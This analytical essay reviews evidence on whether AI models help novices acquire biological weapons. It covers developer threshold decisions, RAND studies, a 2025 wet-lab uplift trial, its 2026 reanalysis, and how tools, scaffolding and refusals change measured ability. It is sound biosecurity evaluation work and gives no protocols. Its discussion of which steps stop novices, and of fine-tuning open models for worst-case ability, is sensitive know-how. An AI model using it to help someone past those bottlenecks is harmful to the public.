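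Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Google's model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported that it had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach an early alert threshold. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off only a cybersecurity alert. Google sets these alerts below its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, and it said it needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached one.

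Whether a developer can rule out that its model has crossed the threshold depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. A developer with poor tests might be unable to rule out anything, so "we cannot rule it out" does not mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

Claims of this kind can also go out of date quickly, as Google's did within four months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, stated that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL [critical capability level] was not met" by Deep Think. Google had meanwhile revised its framework. The old threshold concerned significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold,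 although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on another. Comparing the labels alone would wrongly suggest that Google's models had become worse at biology.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Of the three companies, only Anthropic published a human trial of the model it was classifying. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Meta had run a trial on Llama 3 a year earlier, so the comparison probably covered only recent models.

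Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. Other participants also had Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25% on average, users of Sonnet 4 scored 42% (1.70 times the control group's average), and users of Opus 4 scored 63% (2.53 times). These ratios compare average scores rather than success rates, and every participant made critical errors.

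Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the groups were so small. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group without defining it. If this is the standard deviation among about nine people, the reading that makes the trial most precise, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4 runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, so the true ratio could easily have been above the limit of 2.8. For Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives roughly 1.1 to 2.6, entirely below the limit. If the margins are standard errors or confidence intervals, the trial was too imprecise to clear Sonnet 4 either.

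The upper limit of 5 could not be reached, because the control group averaged 25%, which caps the ratio at 4. Anthropic also offered an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference in scores, it could not be reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, the trial could support a claim that the model was below the threshold, but no result could have met Anthropic's own standard for significant additional risk.

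The trial was also only part of the decision. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier in the year, Anthropic had chosen to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It wanted practice at running them before it had to. Anthropic then had to test whether Opus 4 was clearly below the threshold, in which case it could later remove the protections.

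Other tests supported the trial's result. Some outside specialists told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks that models did on a computer without help. Anthropic treated scores below 0.50 as reassuring and scores above 0.80 as a sign that a model had reached the threshold. Most of the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from design work rather than from writing better laboratory instructions.

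Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on these tasks, and neither score was low enough to be reassuring by itself. Anthropic still released it under the older standard because of its other results. The company therefore weighed the evidence as a whole, which is sensible but makes the decision hard for an outsider to reproduce.

### RAND's two papers

Two RAND papers seem to show an even sharper reversal, but they have different authors and cover different models and questions. In January 2024, RAND suggested that language models "do not substantially increase the risks" of biological attack planning. In June 2025, two of its researchers released a preprint with nearly the opposite claim as its title, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*.

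The 2024 study compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. Brent and McKelvey instead held conversations with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Without a control group, these conversations cannot show how much the guidance adds to what a user could find on the internet, or whether a novice could carry it out. Both papers could be right, because a model can give accurate guidance without improving the average plan.

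Brent and McKelvey spend much of the 2025 paper arguing against treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. They break this practical skill into separate abilities that a model might be able to explain in words. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist with no formal scientific training who taught himself to make explosives and carried out a bombing in 2011. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory work of growing animal viruses.

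The example is good evidence against the idea that only trained people can do such work. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the bomber succeeded using the internet of 2011. If determined amateurs can already learn enough online, a model may add less than the paper's title implies. One success also doesn't show how many people tried and failed. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that following written instructions was not enough and that the bomber repeatedly solved unexpected problems. It leaves open whether AI lowers that barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy".

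The models were newer, but the standard of argument had also changed. RAND's earlier researchers tested whether a model gave a measurable advantage over the internet, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether it could explain the necessary steps. Their conclusion about Claude 3.5 Sonnet also conflicts with Anthropic's judgment that its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below Anthropic's threshold. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the warnings of 2025 came too late, but if Anthropic is right, accurate guidance in a conversation is not enough to reach the threshold.

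RAND published the final version on 31 December 2025, when all three "contemporary" models were more than a year old.

### Abler models, better tests or a new burden of proof?

Models did improve. The clearest evidence is from Anthropic's models, which Deloitte graded under the same updated scheme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a ratio of 1.53 and Opus 4 got 2.53. The update probably explains why an earlier system card gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a ratio of 2.1. The samples were small, but the difference fits a wider pattern. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes a SecureBio chart that tracks leading models on many biology tests, with scores rising on all of them.

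There is less evidence of a large jump at OpenAI. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, and it still scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. SecureBio found that it performed roughly as well as o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the gap.

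OpenAI argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. It did not claim a sudden leap. This is a fair point about gradual progress, but it means that the label changed much more sharply than measured ability did between o3 in April and ChatGPT agent in July.

Better testing also explains some of the shift. In RAND's 2024 trial, one model refused many questions. By 2025, developers were routinely removing safeguards before testing, giving models search and specialist tools, and revising their prompts after failures. Google DeepMind said its "evolving evaluations process" had made it better at finding areas of significant uplift. But better testing can't explain the whole shift, because Google found that Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models to the same prompts.

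Harder tests can also lower scores. The updated grading scheme made Claude 3.7 Sonnet look less helpful, and o3's score on the laboratory-protocol questions fell after OpenAI did more to exclude answers the model could have found online. Researchers would have to retest a 2024 model with the tools and prompts of 2025 to measure how much of the change in judgments came from better elicitation.

The burden of proof shifted partly because models had become too good for the old tests. Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out a dangerous ability from tests that can establish it, and most of its tests were of the first, easier kind. A developer can be fairly confident that a model is safe to release if it cannot answer questions that any weapon-maker would have to answer. Once a model can answer them, the developer loses that reason for confidence but learns little about whether the model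 would help a novice.

By spring 2025, several tests were no longer reassuring. Anthropic considered one virology benchmark saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the expert average. OpenAI said its long-form questions about biological threats were approaching saturation too. Stronger evidence of safety would have required human trials, which most developers had not run on their latest models.

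Developers also chose how to act on this uncertainty. OpenAI defines "High" capability as the ability to give novices meaningful help, and it applied the label to ChatGPT agent without having established that the model could do so.

The baseline for measuring AI's help had also changed. In 2024, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with existing resources such as the internet, but its 2025 definition of "High" compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the tools of 2023, and Google compares its models with not using generative AI at all. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small improvements from hiding an increase in risk. But it also means a new model could reach a threshold while adding nothing to what people can already do with older models.

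If developers had demanded proof of danger in 2025, none of the three models would have received extra safeguards for biological risk. The RAND and OpenAI trials could not have provided proof of safety if developers had demanded it in January 2024, because both were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. However, the models' plain limitations gave developers another reason for confidence at that time, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had relied on those limitations "until now".

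The new burden of proof therefore explains most of the change in what developers said, and better models explain much of the timing. Improved elicitation probably made the change happen earlier, but the published results aren't enough to tell how much earlier.

### Did the warnings outrun the evidence?

Epoch AI objected that developers' tests missed physical obstacles, and in June 2025 it also asked whether Anthropic's results supported its decision. *AI and biological risk*, a later essay on forecasting these thresholds, points out that it was also unclear where the limits of 2.8 and 5 came from. Anthropic attributed them to its own "threat analysis" but did not publish enough detail for others to check it.

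OpenAI's own system card could give critics further support. Seven biosecurity experts who spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent thought it could greatly help graduate students and other researchers who have laboratory experience. They said less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model made mistakes that could set even semi-experienced people back by months. OpenAI's threshold is about novices with basic relevant training, so the experts were most confident about people it was not mainly meant to cover. They did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice.

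Developers argue that safeguards should not have to wait for proof that a model is dangerous. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but said it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), said the company could not be sure ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk".

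This is a good defence of the safeguards, especially because developers can relax them later. Wrongly blocking some legitimate biology questions does real harm, but little compared with helping someone start an epidemic. The argument would need better evidence if the safeguards did much more harm or were hard to reverse.

OpenAI's July 2025 decision does not prove that ChatGPT agent could help novices make a weapon. Citing it as proof repeats the mistake of treating the company's 2024 trial as proof that GPT-4 could not.

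## Does the null result of the 2025 wet-lab trial hold for newer models?

Sceptics of the early warnings and critics of the 2025 threshold decisions both wanted a trial in which people did the laboratory work themselves. Hong and colleagues ran one in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research non-profit, and it produced a null result.

In November 2026, researchers who reviewed the participants' records reported that many participants with access to AI models had failed after making a wrong choice at a computer. They also reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind such failures. This is a good reason not to apply the null result to current models, but it doesn't show how much more a current model would help.

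### How the trial worked

The team recruited 153 novices around Boston, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

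The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. Participants started with a test in measuring small volumes of liquid, followed by three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last task involved measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out what the equipment did and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

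The scientists who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model. After the laboratory work ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because it had given participants only small amounts of some materials. It did this before learning which participants were in which group, so it could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group. Four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

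### What happened

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). A one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, gave a p-value of 0.759.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
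| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

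The group with models led on two of the three core tasks but came out slightly behind in completing all three. Fourteen of its members produced the virus, against nine in the control group, but only four of those 14 had also succeeded at the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine. Active Site points out that with totals this small, one or two lucky people can decide which group is ahead.

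The lead of the group with models in virus production partly reflects its lead in cell culture, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the virus. Of those who succeeded at cell culture, 26% in the group with models and 21% in the control group went on to produce the virus.

Cell culture provides the best evidence that the models helped. The one-sided p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a two-sided test would have given roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). That result would be significant on its own, but it excludes everyone who dropped out, and it is the most favourable of several comparisons that Hong and colleagues made without correcting for their number. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner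 on average, counting those who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial, and they typically needed three attempts rather than four.

Most people did not finish most tasks, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far they got. They divided the four tasks after the opening test into 22 steps, with the first step of each task being to start it. A larger share of the group with models reached every step except the last one in molecular cloning.

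This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps overlap. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so the same early lead is counted at several steps. A fairer analysis uses a statistical model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further. That is decent evidence that AI helped people make some progress. The people who got further might have finished with more time, but that is a guess, and in cloning the early lead had disappeared by the end.

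Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one analysis and estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For all three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The second estimate is above 1, even though the group with models did slightly worse on that measure, because the method also uses results from the other tasks, where that group mostly did better. This makes more sense if models help to a similar degree with different tasks than if they help with some and mislead people on others. The team also chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so 1.42 is a reasonable best guess but weak evidence that the true figure is above 1.

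### What the trial excludes

For the models of mid-2025, the trial rules out the large effect that many people expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for a rise in end-to-end completion from about 19% to 40%, or about 21 percentage points. The experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, or 15 points. The upper end of the interval for the difference was 6.9 points.

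The trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, since the interval for the ratio runs up to 2.62. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, so a doubling would add less than seven percentage points. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise it to about 17%.

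So whether the result is reassuring depends on the limit a reader would have set for an equivalence test. Someone who had decided beforehand that any gain under 10 points was harmless could say that the trial ruled out a harmful one, but someone who had set the limit at a doubling could not. Hong and colleagues set no such limit because they designed the trial to look for a benefit. Their summary, that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion, is fair if "substantially" refers to percentage points but too strong if it refers to the ratio.

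Some limits of the finding are unrelated to the age of the models. The participants were all novices. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the core tasks as separate exercises rather than as one project. METR notes that the trial directly addressed only one threat, an untrained person using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise could not do. The risk from trained biologists would be an open question even if no newer models had been released. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

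### Where people with models went wrong

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models of the same generation as those in the wet-lab trial had given novices large gains on computer-based biology tasks. Some people took the contrasting wet-lab result as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the real barrier, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Better models could remove the second obstacle far more easily than the first.

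Molecular cloning is a useful task for examining this question because it begins with a puzzle that people can solve entirely at a computer. Before starting work at the bench, participants had to work out which of the available DNA pieces would fit together to make the required product, and by what method.

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often gave wrong answers to this puzzle. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. By the trial's original count, though, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so by that count nearly all the failures came later, in the laboratory.

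*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that this count was misleading. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The analysts therefore reclassified everyone by the DNA they had used in their last attempt.

| What happened to the 77 people with models | Original count | Reanalysis |
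|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong materials or method | 4 | 31 |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the reanalysis, 27 people had used the wrong materials and four more had used the right materials with the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded in the lab. The success rate at that stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

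The null result still stands as a description of the trial, because the number of people who succeeded and the comparison with the control group did not change. The explanation for it did change, at least for this task. A wrong choice at the computer stopped 31 people, nearly twice as many as failed after making a workable choice. Those 31 cases count against citing the trial as proof that a lack of hands-on skill is what holds novices back.

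A participant may make a wrong choice because the model gave a wrong answer, but also because they left out information the model needed or ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues read the conversations as well as the notebooks. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that mid-2025 models performed much worse than newer ones on poorly written questions. Novices are likely to write poor questions, so this weakness probably matters as much as the incorrect advice.

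### Would better advice mean greater uplift?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they infer that future studies "could find greater uplift". That possibility is well supported, because a model that gives the right answer removes an obstacle that stopped a large share of the participants, and there is no obvious reason why it would make people worse at the rest of the work. It is much harder to estimate today's uplift from this finding.

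The 41% comes from only 29 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. More importantly, these people solved the puzzle despite unreliable advice, so they may have been more careful or more able than the others, and therefore more likely to succeed at the bench as well. Hong and colleagues found some evidence that such ability mattered in cell culture, where people who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were significantly more likely to succeed across the trial as a whole, though the link was not statistically significant among those with models alone. If the same was true in cloning, giving everyone the right answer would not give everyone a 41% chance of success.

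Classifying people by their last attempt may also exaggerate the importance of the puzzle. Someone might have started with the right materials, made a mistake at the bench, blamed the materials and switched to the wrong ones. The reanalysis would count that person as having failed at the computer, although the original mistake was in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that nobody can know whether people who chose the wrong materials would have failed later anyway, and they say only that the bench success rate "could be as high as" 41%.

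The most generous assumption is that all 60 people who requested materials would have made a workable choice with better advice, and that 41% of them would then have succeeded. About 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the control group, which would be a considerable gain on that one task. At the other extreme, if all 31 people whose choice was unworkable would have failed at the bench anyway, perfect advice would have left the figure at 16%.

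End-to-end completion would have changed less. In the actual trial, a third of the people with models who succeeded at cloning also succeeded at the other two core tasks. If that proportion held, 25 successes at cloning would mean about eight people completing all three core tasks, or 11%, against 6.6% in the control group. The original trial had not ruled out a gain of that size, roughly four percentage points. Even on generous assumptions, correcting this one kind of mistake would not have produced the effect forecasters expected. A large effect would require newer models to help with the other core tasks too.

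Newer models may well help participants more than the trial's models did, but nobody has tested their better advice on people. Analysts who find that a newer model correctly answers questions an older one got wrong learn only about the quality of its advice. A participant also has to ask the question, supply the right information, believe the answer, carry it out and deal with whatever happens next. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored the people using them, even though the tasks involved no laboratory work.

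Later steps could also become the next obstacle. Seventeen of the 29 people who made a workable choice still did not succeed, and no more than 18% of either group managed virus production. Someone whose experiment has failed needs to know why, which often means interpreting a blurry image or contradictory results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks of this kind and reported improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, as well as areas where models still fall short. Models are improving at a skill the trial's participants badly needed, but their remaining weaknesses are in the kind of help that matters most after planning.

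New models also don't always improve in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a model that was highly capable on biology benchmarks, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. A correction that came sometime between mid-2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence that uplift rises with every release.

Safeguards also complicate the comparison, because the trial's participants used models without the usual filters, while most people use current models with filters on. In SecureBio's tests, every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its full production safeguards refused a task that involved helping someone evade screening. Repeating the trial without filters would measure how much a new model can help a novice, but an ordinary user could get much less help. Anyone estimating current risk has to specify which of the two they mean.

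Even with these objections, the old result is not a good guide to current models. Applying it to them requires assuming that newer models are no better at the steps where people got stuck, and that assumption now looks false for one important step. A 2026 model would probably help novices more with molecular cloning than the mid-2025 models did. The reanalysis doesn't support a sound estimate of how much more, and the effect on end-to-end completion is even less certain.

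### Has anyone repeated the trial?

A search in early December 2026 found no published repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining the method, and it presents the 2025 results as a baseline for later comparisons. An unannounced repeat may be under way.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to repeating the trial. The first one cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Its researcher on the project compares this with an estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. The researcher thinks too few people can run such a study, and proposes running one about twice a year. Much of the preparation is already done, including testing the tasks and getting a realistic idea of how well novices do without AI, which the first team had badly overestimated.

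If newer models raised end-to-end completion to the 11% in the calculation above and the control group stayed at 6.6%, a repeat of the trial with the same number of people would have at best about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance would take roughly 600 people in each group. A second null result from 150 people could therefore appear even if the models had improved, although a trial of that size would have a good chance of detecting a much larger gain. Results for the individual tasks would be more informative, especially for cloning. A repeat could test the reanalysis's prediction that people with a 2026 model would choose the right materials far more often and that more of them would then succeed.

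## Can a model's measured ability rise after the study is over?

If researchers repeated an old trial with the same model, they might get a better result. What people achieve with a model depends partly on its tools, how long it can work on a problem, the software around it, any further training and the users' skill. All of these can improve after a study ends, so a finding can go out of date even if nobody releases a new model.

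A released model therefore has no single score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability, without a description of the elicitation, applies only to one way of testing the model.

### Gains without a new model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. It reviews five kinds of technique: giving a model tools such as a web browser, wording requests better, running the model inside software that organises its work, choosing the best of many answers, and training the model further on better data.

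The researchers compared these techniques by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model that took 100 units of computing to train scores 60% on a test when it has a web browser. If a model without a browser would need 500 units to score 60%, the browser's "compute-equivalent gain" is 500 divided by 100, or 5. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20, while any further training typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. In one case, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train.

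Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, mostly on skills such as arithmetic, coding and general knowledge. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their products, so a current model can't gain from them a second time. The review is good evidence that large, cheap gains were possible in 2023, but it doesn't show how much a 2025 model could still improve.

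More recent measurements in biology suggest that the gain depends heavily on the task. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on more than 1,900 research tasks, both with and without web search and the ability to run code. These tools helped a great deal with finding facts in papers, patents and clinical trial records, and with handling DNA sequences. Even with them, models did poorly at extracting information from specialised databases or from figures they first had to find.

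Some of these gains also depend on help that a real user would not have. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, found that a search tool greatly raised models' scores on questions about the biology literature, but the testers had loaded the tool with every paper the questions were about.

The software around a model can matter as much as its tools. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a biological data analysis system whose developers tested GPT-5.4 on 205 questions with different parts of the software removed. The "skills" in the table are written procedures for common jobs, such as inspecting a file or choosing a statistical method.

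| Software around GPT-5.4 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full system with 78 skills | 79.0% |
| 30 general skills only | 60.0% |
| 78 skills but no memory of earlier steps | 56.6% |
| No skills | 42.4% |

The same model's score varied by 37 points, while three different models using the full system scored within about five points of one another. However, the developers were testing their own product, and removing a part from software designed to rely on it may hurt performance more than never having had it. The new software also scored only about six points higher than another system in the report built on GPT-5.4, which scored 73.2%.

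*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends giving models the same or equivalent software when the aim is to compare the models themselves. If each model has its own specially designed software, the test compares whole systems. A 2026 system might beat a 2025 one mainly because of its software, in which case the old model might do nearly as well with the same upgrade.

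Letting a model work longer can raise its score too. In cybersecurity tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time it doubled the tokens (short pieces of text) a model could use per attempt. If each doubling added three points, going from one million tokens to one billion, which takes about ten doublings, would add about 30 points. In July 2026, AISI reported that tests with fixed limits could also understate models' abilities in other fields.

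But The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* notes that the extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. It makes little difference when feedback is missing or slow, and on a medical benchmark every model stopped improving within the standard limit. The same probably applies in biology, where software can check some computer-based designs within seconds, but a laboratory experiment may take days to show whether a model's advice was right.

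### What users leave unused

A model may also have knowledge that it doesn't use until someone asks in the right way. For a benchmark called *LabBench*, which is separate from LABBench2, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents 20 decisions from real laboratory records. They then retested GPT-6 Astra on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, adding one sentence to each task that directed it to evidence it already had. It got all five right.

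The hints contained no new biology, so the model evidently had the knowledge it needed. But the people who wrote the hints knew the right answers, which a novice would not. One hint was to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, which is most of the solution. Reilly and colleagues also ran each task only once with the hint and once without, so chance may explain some of the changes.

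Ordinary users often get less out of a model than it achieves alone. On one molecular biology test in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone scored 49% and novices using models averaged 25%. The gap was wider in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford study of AI health advice that Axios wrote about. In that study, 1,298 members of the public each considered one or two medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, most of whom used web searches or their own knowledge, did significantly better than the people using models.

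Bean and colleagues could see where the models' advantage disappeared. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, and when they missed one, it was often because people had left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Many people then left a correct suggestion out of their final answer, perhaps because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were right. Better interfaces or more practice might prevent some of these losses without changing the model, though a study of health advice cannot show how much they would help someone doing biology.

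The wet-lab trial provides more direct evidence. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Total use per participant over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial doesn't show that these people would have done better if they had used the models more. Neither heavier use nor more uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. The estimates were imprecise, and for heavier use they were consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to a large benefit. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. METR's researcher on the trial thinks more data is needed to find out whether uploading images helps.

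Practice alone may not close the gap either. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped. Measured ability could also rise later because, as METR's researcher points out, other developers may need months to build useful tools around a new model. Claude Opus 4 was weeks old when the wet-lab trial began, so participants could not have benefited from any tools that came later.

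### When a refusal looks like ignorance

A model that declines to answer a question can seem not to know the answer. SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 shows how much this can distort a comparison. On a test of practical knowledge about high-concern pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the questions. Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. With refusals marked as wrong, Opus 4 could not have scored above 10%, or GPT-5.4 above 65%.

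SecureBio instead used refusal-corrected scoring, which leaves out the questions a model refused and averages the rest. On that measure, both older models beat GPT-5.5. A chart of uncorrected scores would have shown a very large improvement from Opus 4 to GPT-5.5, even though Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered.

Correcting for refusals can also mislead, because the questions a model refuses may be harder than those it answers. Suppose GPT-5.4 got 66% on the questions it answered and would have got 50% on those it refused. Its score on the whole test would have been about 60%, below GPT-5.5's. The problem is worse for Opus 4, because its corrected score covers less than a tenth of the test. Researchers could score every model on only the questions that all of them answered, but with refusal rates this high, few might be left.

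Some refusals were also incomplete. On one planning task, every GPT-5.5 run contained a refusal statement, but the model earned some marks for what it wrote afterwards. Scoring those runs as zero would understate the help it gave, and excluding them would leave that help out of the results. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the assessment, so the scores don't show how much help the public would get.

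### Estimating the upper limit in advance

Refusals are less reassuring for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers cannot withdraw these models or tighten their safeguards after release. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to estimate how capable a skilled, well-funded group could make the larger one in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

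On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two did about equally well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group judged the altered model to be below the "High" threshold. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk.

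This is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone, which scored zero on one set of questions because it refused to answer them. But it is still an estimate. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum ability, partly because they had limited data and used simple tools. They also compared test scores rather than running a trial with people. On the other hand, they did not alter the competing open models in the same way, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

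The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring because a model close to o3's level may have been close to the point where OpenAI required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had put o3 below the "High" threshold but treated ChatGPT agent, which did about as well on most of SecureBio's tasks, as "High".

Davidson and colleagues suggested a simpler precaution in 2023, a "safety buffer" in which developers add protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A worst-case study can help a developer decide how large the buffer should be, but people may still find better techniques after the model is released.

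### Is a negative result a lower bound?

A model's test score is usually a lower bound on what it can do. If a model solves 40% of a set of problems with basic tools, someone using it with better tools should be able to match that, because they can still use the basic ones. This assumes the test was fair and the score was not a fluke. Leaked answers, generous grading or hints from someone who knows the solution can raise a score above what a real user would achieve.

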